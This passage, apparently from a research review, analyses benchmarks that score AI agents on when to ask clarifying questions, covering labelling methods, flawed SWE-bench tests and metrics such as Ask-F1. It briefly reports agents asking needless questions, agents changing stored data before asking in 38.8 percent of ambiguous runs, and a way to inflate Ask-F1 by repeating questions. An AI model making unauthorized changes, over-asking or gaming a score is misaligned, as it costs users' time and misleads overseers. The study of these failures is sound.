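Vijayvargiya and colleagues count only questions in the first three turns, on the grounds that models rarely recover if they fail to engage early. An agent that reads the code for ten turns and then asks a good question is scored as if it never asked. This is harsh because searching first is often more efficient, and the Claude Sonnet models tended to explore the code before asking. The paper's missed-question rates may therefore be too high, and its unnecessary-question rates may be too low because needless questions after the third turn aren't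 counted.

The summaries also look very different from the full issues. On average, a summary contained about 18 percent of the words in the full issue and 9 percent of its named entities, such as functions and files. Agents given the full issues also received hints from the developers' discussion. An agent could do very well by asking whenever the description is short, without working out what is missing. High discrimination on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model recognizes gaps. Low discrimination is stronger evidence that it doesn't, at least for a model that is willing to ask, because the difference was so easy to see. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers who judged the full issues complete were right.

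All six models have since given way to newer ones.

### Newer models and smaller edits

Stoisser and colleagues ran a paired test on newer models, using edits that were much harder to notice. They gave each agent the complete and incomplete versions of 51 tasks where the edit made the prediction target unclear, like the bike-sharing task, and 61 where it made the scoring metric unclear. The metric determines, for example, whether an agent should submit probabilities or yes-or-no answers when it predicts which aerial photographs show a cactus. In the incomplete version of that task, only the sentence naming the metric changes, and it now refers to "a standard evaluation procedure for this task". The data and submission format stay the same, so the agent cannot use the length of the description to tell whether something is missing.

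Before building a model, the agent could look through the data and then had to write either one question of fewer than 50 words or "NONE". The permissive instructions only offered this choice. Under the conservative instructions, the agent was also told to ask only if it could not find the answer in the prompt or the data, and was warned of a penalty for unnecessary questions.

The table gives the share of tasks on which each agent asked, with discrimination in percentage points.

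| Tasks and model | Permissive: incomplete | Permissive: complete | Permissive: discrimination | Conservative: incomplete | Conservative: complete | Conservative: discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unclear target** | | | | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 51% | 47 | 94% | 0% | 94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 88% | 10 | 96% | 2% | 94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 65% | 29 | 33% | 4% | 29 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100% | 98% | 2 | 51% | 8% | 43 |
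| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 67% | 2% | 65 |
| **Unclear metric** | | | | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 33% | 67 | 70% | 0% | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 95% | 0 | 16% | 5% | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 87% | 13 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 79% | 87% | −8 | 0% | 5% | −5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 5% | 5% | 0 |

GPT-5.4's results on the target tasks show the difference between willingness to ask and discrimination most clearly. Conservative instructions reduced its willingness from about 80 to 19 percent but made it no better at choosing when to ask, and its discrimination stayed at 29 points.

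An agent that always asks may still be able to tell incomplete tasks from complete ones. With permissive instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked on every target task, so its discrimination was zero. With conservative instructions, it asked on 67 percent of the incomplete tasks and only 2 percent of the complete ones. Researchers who tested it only with the permissive instructions would have concluded that it could not tell the two apart.

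On the metric tasks, only Gemini 3.1 Pro distinguished well between incomplete and complete requests. The other four models stayed between −8 and 13 points, and a single task changes a rate by almost 2 points. This may be because the metric tasks were edited less. On the target tasks, Stoisser and colleagues also replaced the column names with labels such as f_01 and val_1, which may have alerted agents that something was missing. When agents could not ask questions, Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning or code explicitly acknowledged the unclear target in 64 percent of runs, but never the unclear metric. However, the two sets of tasks come from different benchmarks, and the researchers advise against comparing effect sizes between them.

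The very high rates under permissive instructions are also partly due to the procedure, which required every agent to either write a question or decline to. An agent in the middle of a job would have to decide to stop without being prompted, so it would probably ask less often. The discrimination scores are more informative here than the willingness scores.

Researchers can also use complete controls to see what agents ask when nothing is missing. A judge model found little sign that the questions pointed to gaps in these tasks that the researchers had overlooked. With permissive instructions, 88 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's questions on complete target tasks concerned style preferences, and 85 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's questions on complete metric tasks were outside the permitted scope, such as requests for modelling advice.

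### Other evidence on recent models

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) mainly tests whether agents make unauthorized changes to stored data. An agent could avoid such changes by asking every time, so the benchmark also measures needless questions on 156 unambiguous tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of needless questions, at 17.3 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest, at 2.6 percent. On the ambiguous tasks, the agents changed data before asking in 38.8 percent of 495 runs.

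This reverses the order of the two Gemini models. In the tests by Stoisser and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash asked on complete tasks much more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro under permissive instructions, and slightly more often under conservative ones. The kind of work may explain some of the difference, but the definitions of needless asking also differ. *Task Success Is Not Enough* counts a run as needless clarification only if the agent changed nothing, failed the task and ended with a question, so it excludes an agent that asks needlessly, gets an answer and finishes the job. Every run it counts is therefore a failure, which helps explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest success rate on these tasks, 81.4 percent against 94.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

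*PersonaCUABench* covers newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. On information tasks, where users most often left requirements unsaid, GPT-6 Astra asked questions in 23.0 percent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 percent. No other model exceeded 5 percent. Of the 609 questions all the models asked, 24 percent were about a requirement the user had omitted, 53 percent were about one the user had already stated, and 23 percent were about no requirement at all.

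The questions in the last two groups, 76 percent of the total, were not necessarily needless. On tasks that required an action, agents asked questions in 78 percent of cases where the user wanted to review the action first, mostly to confirm it, compared with 16 percent where the user told the agent to act. A question that confirms an action may repeat a requirement the user has stated, but users who wanted to review the action had requested that check. The group percentages also count questions, and one task can contain several, so they do not show the share of complete tasks on which GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would interrupt.

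### Benchmarks with and without complete tasks

IN3, a benchmark that *Tell Me More!* (2024) introduced for detecting unstated intentions, includes both vague instructions, which the agent should ask about, and clear ones, which it should pass on for execution. *CLEAT* reports how often several methods, using the small model Qwen3-4B, judged correctly whether an IN3 instruction was underspecified. The unaided model was right 65.7 percent of the time, and INTENT-SIM, Zhang and Choi's method of estimating uncertainty from possible intents, was right 73.1 percent of the time. Accuracy counts missed questions and needless ones together, so the 7.4-point gain could come from fewer of either or both.

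Some benchmarks focus on faulty requests. *Learning to Ask* (2024) built NoisyToolBench to test how models use tools when the user's instructions are imperfect, and sorted the faults into four categories. Scores on these instructions can show that a prompting method gets models to ask and that the answers help, but not whether it would also make models question instructions that have nothing wrong with them.

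*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed one to three pieces of information from each of 419 programming problems. At every turn the model had to write either code or a single question. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.29 questions per problem and Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22, while about 1.65 were needed. Newer models have since replaced both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly under-asked. Gemini 2.5 Flash's higher figure is harder to interpret, since the model might recognize gaps more often or just ask more readily. *ClarifyCodeBench* also gave the models the complete problems, and the number of questions they asked there could have settled this, but for those problems the paper reports only how often the code was correct.

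They do have a score intended to discourage unnecessary questions:

score = exp(−(*n* − *K*)² / 2*σ*²)

Here *n* is the number of rounds in which the model asks a question, *K* is the number of gaps plus one, and *σ* is about 0.425*K*. The added one counts the final round, in which the model writes the code, but *n* as defined excludes that round. For a problem with one gap, *K* is 2, so a model that asks the one necessary question scores 0.5, while a model that adds a superfluous question scores 1. Read literally, the formula gives its highest score to a model that asks one question too many. Even a corrected version would apply only to problems that need at least one question.

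*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), which tests more recent models, has the same gap. Its 516 tasks, set in simulated email, shopping and music apps, were all modified to require the agent to consult the user. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, asked 69.4 percent of the expected questions and completed 48.6 percent of the tasks. With GPT-5.5, the figures were 63.8 and 41.8 percent. The prompt told agents to ask for help instead of making assumptions, so the fairly high rates of expected questions could reflect following the prompt as much as noticing missing information.

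Chen and colleagues also report precision, the share of an agent's questions that were among the expected ones. Precision was 59.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 62.5 percent for GPT-5.5. They leave it out of the main score because a question they had not anticipated may still be reasonable. Precision would not reveal a habitual question either. If the manager's agent always asked whether to rank by revenue or orders, it would have perfect precision on incomplete requests, but it would also ask a manager who had already specified the ranking.

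One of their example tasks does contain a question that the agent should not ask. A user wants a coffee maker within a price limit and tells the agent to ask for confirmation under a condition that doesn't apply. If the agent asks anyway, the simulated user replies that the question was unnecessary. But the evaluation listed for the task checks only that the order is correct, so asking doesn't lower the agent's score.

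Adding a full control would take little extra work. Chen and colleagues already ran GPT-5.5 on the modified tasks with all the missing information supplied at the start, and it completed 78.1 percent of them. It completed 85.3 percent of the original tasks, which need no input from the user. Chen and colleagues report only success rates for these two sets of runs. If the agent could still message the user, counting the runs in which it did so would give an unnecessary-question rate for each set.

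## What counts as an incomplete task

Both error rates depend on the ambiguity label, which records whether each test task needed a question. Researchers can assign this label in four ways. They can have someone read the request, rely on having deleted something from it, have experts study the task together with its files, or let agents attempt the task and look at the results.

These methods can give the same request different labels:

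| Request | Reader of the text | Deletion | Expert who knows the files | Agents' attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "List our top customers", with a reporting guide on the drive | Incomplete | Incomplete | Complete | Complete, if the agents find the guide |
| "List our top customers", with no guide | Incomplete | Incomplete | Incomplete | Depends on how the agents guess |
| "Find me all users", shortened from a request for users aged 18 to 34 | Complete | Incomplete | Complete | Complete, but a different task |

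The last request is an example from Pu and colleagues. No reader of the short version would notice that the age range is missing, and an agent that asked about it would seem odd. But the request still counts as incomplete if the label is based on deletion.

Reading the request is the quickest method, but the reader judges only the words, not what the agent could look up. Paired tests use deletion because it gives researchers exact control over what is missing, but deleting a detail doesn't show that anyone needs it.

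Expert annotators can take a task's files into account. For *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) had specialists write three to five blockers into each of 300 coding and database tasks. A blocker is a specific gap that the agent must resolve to do the task correctly. Each one had to be realistic, fit the existing task, have a single exact answer, and reveal nothing about the other blockers. The answer also had to be absent from everything the agent could read and practically impossible to guess. For example, the number of retries after a failed connection would not qualify, because an experienced developer would guess three.

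Auditors reviewed each task in five or six rounds. Trinh and colleagues then ran agents on the task and kept it only if reference models had a pass rate of at most 5 percent without asking and at least one model came close to 90 percent when given all the answers. These checks make it fairly safe to count a failure to ask as an error on these tasks. They also exclude tasks where an agent's guess would be right half the time.

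### Labels from agents' attempts

Pu and colleagues use agents' attempts to label the tasks themselves. Their benchmark, LHAW, takes complete tasks from TheAgentCompany (simulated office work), SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) and MCP-Atlas (use of connected tools). A language model removes one or two pieces of information from each task, and an agent then attempts the shortened version several times without a user to ask.

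Each attempt ends in a terminal state, which is the list of checkpoints the agent passed and failed. Let *n* be the number of attempts, *c* the number that succeeded, and *k* the number of different terminal states. The rules are:

| Class | Rule | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | *c* = 0 | The agent always fails without the missing information |
| Divergent | *c* > 0 and *k* > 1 | The outcome varies between attempts |
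| Benign | *c* > 0 and *k* = 1 | The agent reliably infers what is missing |
| New task | *c* = 0 and *k* = 1 | The agent always reaches the same result, which fails the original checks |

The rules for outcome-critical and new tasks overlap. If every attempt at a variant fails in the same way, *c* is 0 and *k* is 1, so the variant fits both. Pu and colleagues use a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, to decide these cases from the shortened prompt and the agent's final responses. If all attempts gave the same answer and that answer completes the prompt as written, they classify the variant as a new task and discard it.

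The judge's decision can determine whether a request like the manager's stays in the benchmark. Suppose there is no guide, the manager wants a ranking by orders, and the agent ranks by revenue every time, so all attempts fail in the same way. The judge has instructions to reject an answer that rests on an assumption the prompt doesn't state. If it detects the assumption about revenue, the request stays in the benchmark as outcome-critical. If it accepts the list as a reasonable answer to "List our top customers", the benchmark loses a clear case of under-asking.

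An agent that picks a ranking at random each time has a 75 percent chance of getting at least one right and one wrong over three attempts, which would give the request another label, divergent. Only the manager can settle the ranking in either case, but the label depends on how the agent guesses.

A literal reading of the rules also puts some tasks in unexpected classes. An agent succeeds on MCP-Atlas if it passes 75 percent of the checkpoints, so a task counts as divergent when three attempts all succeed but miss different checkpoints. On SWE-Bench Pro, an agent must avoid breaking existing features to succeed, but the terminal state doesn't include the tests for this. Two attempts can therefore have the same terminal state even though one succeeded and the other failed, and the task would count as benign.

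The published labels are also based on only three attempts per task. If an agent succeeds at a task 30 percent of the time, it has a 34 percent chance (0.7³) of failing all three attempts, so about a third of such tasks would look outcome-critical. An agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time is equally likely to succeed on all three, which may make the task look benign.

### What deletion alone gets wrong

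Labels based on trials can be used to check labels based on deletion. Pu and colleagues deleted information from 13 office tasks to make 233 shortened variants, then ran Gemini 3 Flash on them. They classified 146 variants as outcome-critical, 54 as divergent, 15 as benign and 18 as new tasks. If these trial labels are right, the benign variants had a gap the agent could reliably fill and the new tasks had no gap at all. Together, these two groups make up 14 percent of the variants.

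In one example, the original task asks for a spreadsheet with sky-blue headers and all cell values "horizontally centered in their cells". With the alignment deleted, the agent has to "make sure all cell values are in their cells", which is true of any spreadsheet.

When the researchers replaced the details with vague words instead, outcome-critical variants rose to 173 and benign ones fell to 5. The researchers suggest that a phrase like "the file" leads agents to confidently assume the wrong thing, while omitting the detail may alert them to the gap. That would make a vague request the harder test, because its wording looks complete.

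Agents can also fail for reasons other than missing information. With the complete prompts, the five models that Pu and colleagues tested solved only 45 to 63 percent of the office tasks from which the outcome-critical variants were made, even when one success in three attempts counted as solving the task. Some of the failures on the shortened versions would therefore probably have occurred even if the user had supplied the missing information. Trinh and colleagues reduce this problem by including a check with all answers supplied.

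### One log, three sets of error rates

Suppose an agent works through 100 tasks, of which 40 are outcome-critical, 30 divergent and 30 benign. (Pu and colleagues aimed for this mix in their office tasks.) The agent asks a question on 36 of the outcome-critical tasks, 18 of the divergent ones and 9 of the benign ones. Its error rates depend on which classes need a question:

| Classes that need a question | Missed-question rate | Unnecessary-question rate | Discrimination |
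|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | 4 of 40, or 10% | 27 of 60, or 45% | 45 points |
| Outcome-critical and divergent | 16 of 70, or 23% | 9 of 30, or 30% | 47 points |
| All three | 37 of 100, or 37% | Undefined | Undefined |

If only outcome-critical tasks need a question, the agent mainly over-asks, and a developer would try to make it ask less. If all three classes need one, the agent can only under-ask, and the developer would try to make it ask more. The unnecessary-question rate is then undefined because its denominator, the number of complete tasks, is zero. Discrimination is almost the same in the first two rows, so a paper that reported only discrimination would hide the change in the balance between over-asking and under-asking.

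Treating all three classes as incomplete means labelling every task incomplete, since every task had something removed. Choosing between the other two definitions is harder, because a question about a divergent task is worth asking only if a mistake would be serious enough for the user. Only some divergent tasks should therefore count as incomplete.

The mix of tasks also affects the rates. Pu and colleagues chose the proportions in their benchmark, and outcome-critical variants were much more common among the office candidates that deletion produced. Suppose the same agent received 146 outcome-critical, 54 divergent and 15 benign tasks and again asked questions on 90, 60 and 30 percent of them, respectively. If only outcome-critical tasks count as incomplete, its unnecessary-question rate would rise from 45 to 53 percent with no change in its behaviour.

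### Different agents need to ask about different things

A label based on trials depends on the agent as well as the task. GPT-5.2, working without a user, failed in all three attempts on the 31 SWE-Bench Pro variants that Pu and colleagues labelled outcome-critical. Gemini 3 Pro solved 26 percent of them, Gemini 3 Flash 39 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45 percent. GPT-5.2 also solved every divergent and benign variant at least once, as the labelling rules require, so its attempts probably determined the labels. If the researchers had used Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead, about 14 of the 31 variants would have counted as divergent or benign.

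For those 14, proceeding without asking may be a mistake for GPT-5.2 but sensible for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since replaced all four, and a stronger model may infer details that a weaker one has to ask about. If a benchmark's labels stayed fixed, the stronger model would be marked as missing more questions as it got better at inferring details. Researchers could avoid this by repeating the trials for each new model, but then the models would not all be taking the same test.

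An agent may also have a missing detail because the answer was in its training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a Django task whose hidden tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the parameter was probably introduced in Django 4.1 or 4.2. Vijayvargiya and colleagues likewise saw Qwen 3 Coder fill gaps in shortened issues from its own knowledge. Such a gap looks benign in a trial, but an agent would need to ask about the same kind of gap in a company's private code, which the model has never seen.

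What the agent has looked at during the task also matters. Trinh and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6, since replaced by newer models, on their database tasks. It asked about 61 percent of the blockers when it had access to the database and its documentation, and about 11 percent when it had only the task text and the tool for asking questions.

Most of the gaps could not be seen from the request alone. One request refers to an "overall" rating, and the agent learns that this is ambiguous only when it opens the database and finds seven columns with similar names. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because a reader can often spot these in the request itself. For example, one request asks for statistics on northern California schools but names schools in southern California.

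The drop may be partly because the agent could not start the work without the database, so it had fewer occasions to get stuck and ask. The comparison also covers only one model and one kind of task. But a fall of 50 percentage points suggests that someone who labels database requests from their text alone will label many incomplete ones as complete. If an agent then opened the database and asked a good question, that question would be counted as unnecessary.

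Searching can remove the agent's need to ask a question, as with the manager's reporting guide, or reveal that it needs to ask one. A label of "complete" or "incomplete" that is correct before the agent opens any files may therefore be wrong ten steps later.

### Are the complete software issues complete?

Vijayvargiya and colleagues had reason to treat the original issues in SWE-bench Verified as complete. When OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 issues, and OpenAI kept 500 that passed.

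In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500, which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each one, and another team checked every problem they flagged. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4 percent:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 audited tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% |
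| Tests check features the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

For example, one issue asks for type hints to appear in a diagram, but the hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, which the issue never mentions. A working solution that uses a different name fails. In another task, the issue reports one bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two others fixed in the same code change.

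OpenAI deliberately audited tasks that were hard for a model, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the 500, and the unaudited tasks may also have flaws.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read all 500 issues with their tests and judge whether any reasonable correct solution would fail. Both models flagged 117 issues, or 23 percent. In one, Django should stop crashing when someone enters a very large year, but the tests require the exact output "0-0-0", which the issue doesn't mention. On tasks with known answers, the pair of judges caught 89 percent of the overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the sound ones, so 23 percent is a plausible estimate of how many issues have overly strict tests.

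Whether these issues are incomplete depends on what the user wants. The person who reported the missing type hints presumably didn't care what the new function was called. For that person, the issue was complete, the test was too strict, and a question about the name would have been a nuisance. But if the aim is to pass the tests, the issue is incomplete because it doesn't give the name. Annotators also have to decide whether the issue or the test is at fault. In an example from *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), an issue asks for a feature to be marked as outdated, and the human annotators blamed the test, which checks the exact wording of the warning.

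The flaws make middling rates of unnecessary questions uncertain, but they have little effect on the rate for an agent that asks about nearly everything. Suppose all 117 flagged issues did need a question. Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked on 36 percent of the full issues under strong encouragement, so its true rate of unnecessary questions would be between 16 and 47 percent, depending on how many of its questions fell on flagged issues. Llama 3.1 70B, which asked on 95 percent under moderate encouragement, would still have a rate of at least 93 percent.

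In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' experiment, the simulated user could give file locations but otherwise answered only from the issue, so it could not have supplied most of these details. Counting questions about them as unnecessary is therefore defensible within the experiment, but in a real project a maintainer might have known the answers.

SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as the replacement, has similar flaws. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 35 percent of its 731 public tasks, and they report that OpenAI later estimated that about 30 percent were broken. Pu et al. and Trinh et al. both took their coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, but they selected tasks that strong models could solve when no information was missing, which should have removed many of the flawed ones.

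### How far people agree

If annotators disagree about whether a request needs a clarifying question, no agent can match them all. Evidence on how much annotators agree is limited, and the highest agreement figures come from samples with many easy cases.

In *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), two of the authors labelled 80 search queries as clear or ambiguous and disagreed on four. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.875, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But all four disagreements were among the 20 clear queries chosen to be difficult, or one in five of those. Without the 40 clear queries picked at random, kappa would have been about 0.80. As co-authors, the two labellers probably also share an idea of ambiguity that other people would not.

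Aggarwal and Hu's judges are models, but task selection affected their agreement in a similar way. Their kappa was 0.82 on tasks that earlier evidence had marked as overly strict or sound, but 0.61 on the full set of SWE-bench Verified issues, which includes the doubtful cases.

Researchers often remove cases on which annotators disagree, or overrule the annotators. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* kept only software issues on which all annotators agreed and then cleaned the labels by hand, which left 1,076 Python issues labeled for clarity and 833 labeled for test quality. If the paper started from OpenAI's 1,699 reviewed issues and the cleaning only removed issues, annotators agreed unanimously on the clarity of at least 63 percent, and possibly far more. Trinh and colleagues do not report how often their specialists independently agreed that something was a blocker.

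People seem to agree less on which question to ask. In *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018), Rao and Daumé had experienced system administrators choose the best of ten candidate questions about a technical post, and strict agreement was only 0.15. Much of this disagreement may be harmless, because the annotators considered several questions valid for most posts.

*ECLAIR* (2025) used three annotators to decide whether each query needed clarification. If they split two to one, a fourth judged it, and a fifth broke any tie. A query that two of the five annotators would have asked about therefore gets the same "not needed" label as one that nobody would have asked about. An agent that asks in both cases gets two errors, although many users would have welcomed the first question.

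## Scoring both errors together

Suppose a developer has decided which tasks need a question and must choose between two agents. One fails to ask a needed question less often, and the other asks fewer unnecessary questions. To rank them, the developer needs a single score, which has to weight missed questions against unnecessary ones. Most scores in use leave those weights implicit.

The simplest candidate for a combined score is the share of tasks an agent completes, but it ignores how many questions the agent asks and may not even detect under-asking. Zitnik Lab's *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* gives the example of MediQ, a test built on medical cases. A 30-billion-parameter model gets roughly 60 to 70 percent of the cases right from the incomplete description alone, so it could look competent without asking any questions.

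### Ask-F1

Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI published HiL-Bench in April 2026. Its 300 tasks, half coding and half database queries, contain 1,131 blockers, an average of 3.8 per task. In 42 percent of the blockers, a value is missing. For example, one database task is to count "quick pit stops", but the request doesn't define quick. Another 36 percent are ambiguities, such as a filter for countries in the Middle East, and 22 percent are contradictions. Because agents almost never pass these tasks by guessing, the pass rate is a better sign of under-asking in HiL-Bench than in MediQ.

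For over-asking, they add a second score, Ask-F1, which combines two shares:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. In the paper's example, a task has five blockers and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80 percent and its precision 8 percent, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5 percent. The ordinary average would be 44 percent, which would make flooding the user with questions look reasonable.

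A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, decides which questions are relevant. It compares each question with a list of blockers and returns either the stored answer or "irrelevant question". It rejects questions that are too broad, and it matches a question about two blockers to only one of them. An agent that combines two questions in one message therefore has to ask again for the second answer, even though combining them would spare a real user an interruption. On a sample that people had labelled, the model accepted 91 percent of the relevant questions, so a few good questions count against the agent.

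The agents worked in SWE-agent, a research harness, and had three attempts at each task. A task counts as passed if any attempt succeeds. The figures below come from the paper's main table, which differs slightly from its text. (The text puts the best pass rate on coding tasks at 12 percent, for example, and the table at 9.4.)

| Tasks and model | Pass rate, all information given | Pass rate, agent must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
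|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Coding** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
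| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

All four models' success rates fell by more than half when the models had to find the gaps themselves. Precision and recall show how differently they asked questions. The two GPT models asked few questions, and slightly more than half of those were relevant. On database tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved nearly as many blockers as Claude Opus 4.6 but asked 6.6 questions per task, compared with 4.5 for Claude.

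On coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 and the highest pass rate. This is possible because irrelevant questions lower precision but don't make the code worse. The pass rate also depends on how an agent's resolved blockers are distributed across tasks, which Ask-F1 doesn't measure. Two agents can both have a recall of 50 percent, but one that resolves all four blockers on half its tasks can pass those tasks, while one that resolves two of four on every task will pass almost none.

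A rough calculation suggests that this matters for the published figures. Suppose an agent finds each of four blockers independently, with a probability equal to its recall. Claude Opus 4.6, with 61 percent recall on database tasks, would find all four in 14 percent of attempts. Given three attempts per task, it would find all four at least once on 36 percent of tasks, close to its actual pass rate of 39.3 percent. GPT-5.4, with 23 percent recall, would pass fewer than 1 percent of tasks, but it passed 17.3 percent. Its good questions were probably concentrated on a minority of tasks, unless it guessed some of the answers.

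#### What Ask-F1 rewards

If each relevant question resolves a different blocker, Ask-F1 has a simpler form. For an agent that asks *n* questions and resolves *h* of *k* blockers,

Ask-F1 = 2*h* / (*n* + *k*).

Suppose the agent considers one more question, which has a probability *q* of resolving another blocker. The question raises the expected score if

2(*h* + *q*) / (*n* + 1 + *k*) > 2*h* / (*n* + *k*),

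which simplifies to *q* > *h* / (*n* + *k*), or half the current Ask-F1. Ask-F1 thus has an implicit threshold for asking, and the threshold depends on the agent's score instead of on the user's time or the damage from a mistake. An agent with an Ask-F1 of 22 percent, like GPT-5.3-Codex on database tasks, would raise it with any question that has more than an 11 percent chance of being useful. For Claude Opus 4.6, the chance would have to exceed 29 percent. If a question takes the user an hour and a mistake takes a minute to fix, these thresholds stay the same.

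The formula also lets an agent raise its score by repeating a question that has already worked, because precision counts every relevant question. An agent that faces four blockers and asks four questions, one of them relevant, has an Ask-F1 of 25 percent. If it asks the relevant question four more times, its precision rises from 25 to 62.5 percent and its Ask-F1 rises to 36 percent. None of the four models seems to have benefited from this, because the number of relevant questions per task almost exactly matches the number of blockers resolved.

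A more serious limitation is that Ask-F1 is undefined on a complete task. Such a task has no blockers, so recall is zero divided by zero. If the agent correctly asks nothing, precision is also zero divided by zero. A researcher could award 1 for silence and 0 for any question, but the average over complete tasks would then be 1 minus the unnecessary-question rate. HiL-Bench contains no complete tasks, so it penalizes unnecessary questions only where the agent had good reason to ask something.

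#### Scores for newer models

Trinh and colleagues also give results for ten models across both kinds of task. Six of them show how far the pass rate and Ask-F1 can diverge:

| Model | Pass rate | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 50% | 36% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 49% | 40% | 44% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21% | 42% | 23% | 30% |
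| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 48% | 39% | 43% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15% | 29% | 62% | 40% |

GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about the same share of tasks, but their Ask-F1 differed by 13 points. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the benchmark's results page, attributes this to GLM-5.1 asking fewer questions and making better use of the answers. But the published rates imply that GLM-5.1 asked more questions. It resolved 42 percent of 3.8 blockers per task with a precision of 23 percent, so it must have asked about seven questions per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged fewer than five. A simpler explanation is that the two models resolved similar shares of the blockers, and GLM-5.1 asked many more irrelevant questions, which the pass rate does not measure.

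Later models seem to pass far more of these tasks. In October 2026, Scale Labs listed Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 first on HiL-Bench with 79.7, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 with 66.9 and GPT-6 Astra with 65.3. The list doesn't name the metric, but it is probably the pass rate, because the older models' scores on the benchmark's results page match their pass rates. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, scores 27.7 on that page, while its Ask-F1 is 42. If so, the best pass rate has nearly tripled since GPT-5.5's 29 percent.

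An agent can hardly reach 80 percent without resolving most blockers, so the newest models must leave far fewer necessary questions unasked on this benchmark than the earlier ones did. They may also ask more irrelevant questions. Without knowing their precision, a developer can't tell whether Muse Wonder 1.0 asks only four good questions per task or asks forty irrelevant ones as well. All these scores also come from models tested in particular setups, and Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) found in *HiL-Dynamics* that pass rates on HiL-Bench tasks changed considerably with the harness and its instructions.

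### Gain per question

Pu and colleagues score questions by their effect on the result. They ran each agent on the incomplete tasks in LHAW twice, once without a user and once with a simulated user it could ask, and gave it three attempts each time. They then divided the improvement in the pass rate, in percentage points, by the total number of questions:

gain per question = (pass rate with user − pass rate without user) / questions asked

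| Tasks and model | Attempts with a question | Pass rate without user | Gain with user | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MCP-Atlas** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47.0% | +31.0 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46.0% | +26.0 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42.0% | +32.0 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39.0% | +32.0 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44.0% | +21.0 | 0.15 |
| **TheAgentCompany** | | | | |
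| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | 31.8% | +7.1 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 31.7% | +4.8 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 33.8% | +6.5 | 0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 29.4% | +5.9 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 31.8% | +4.2 | 0.10 |
| **SWE-Bench Pro** | | | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 69.0% | +4.0 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69.0% | +22.0 | 0.08 |
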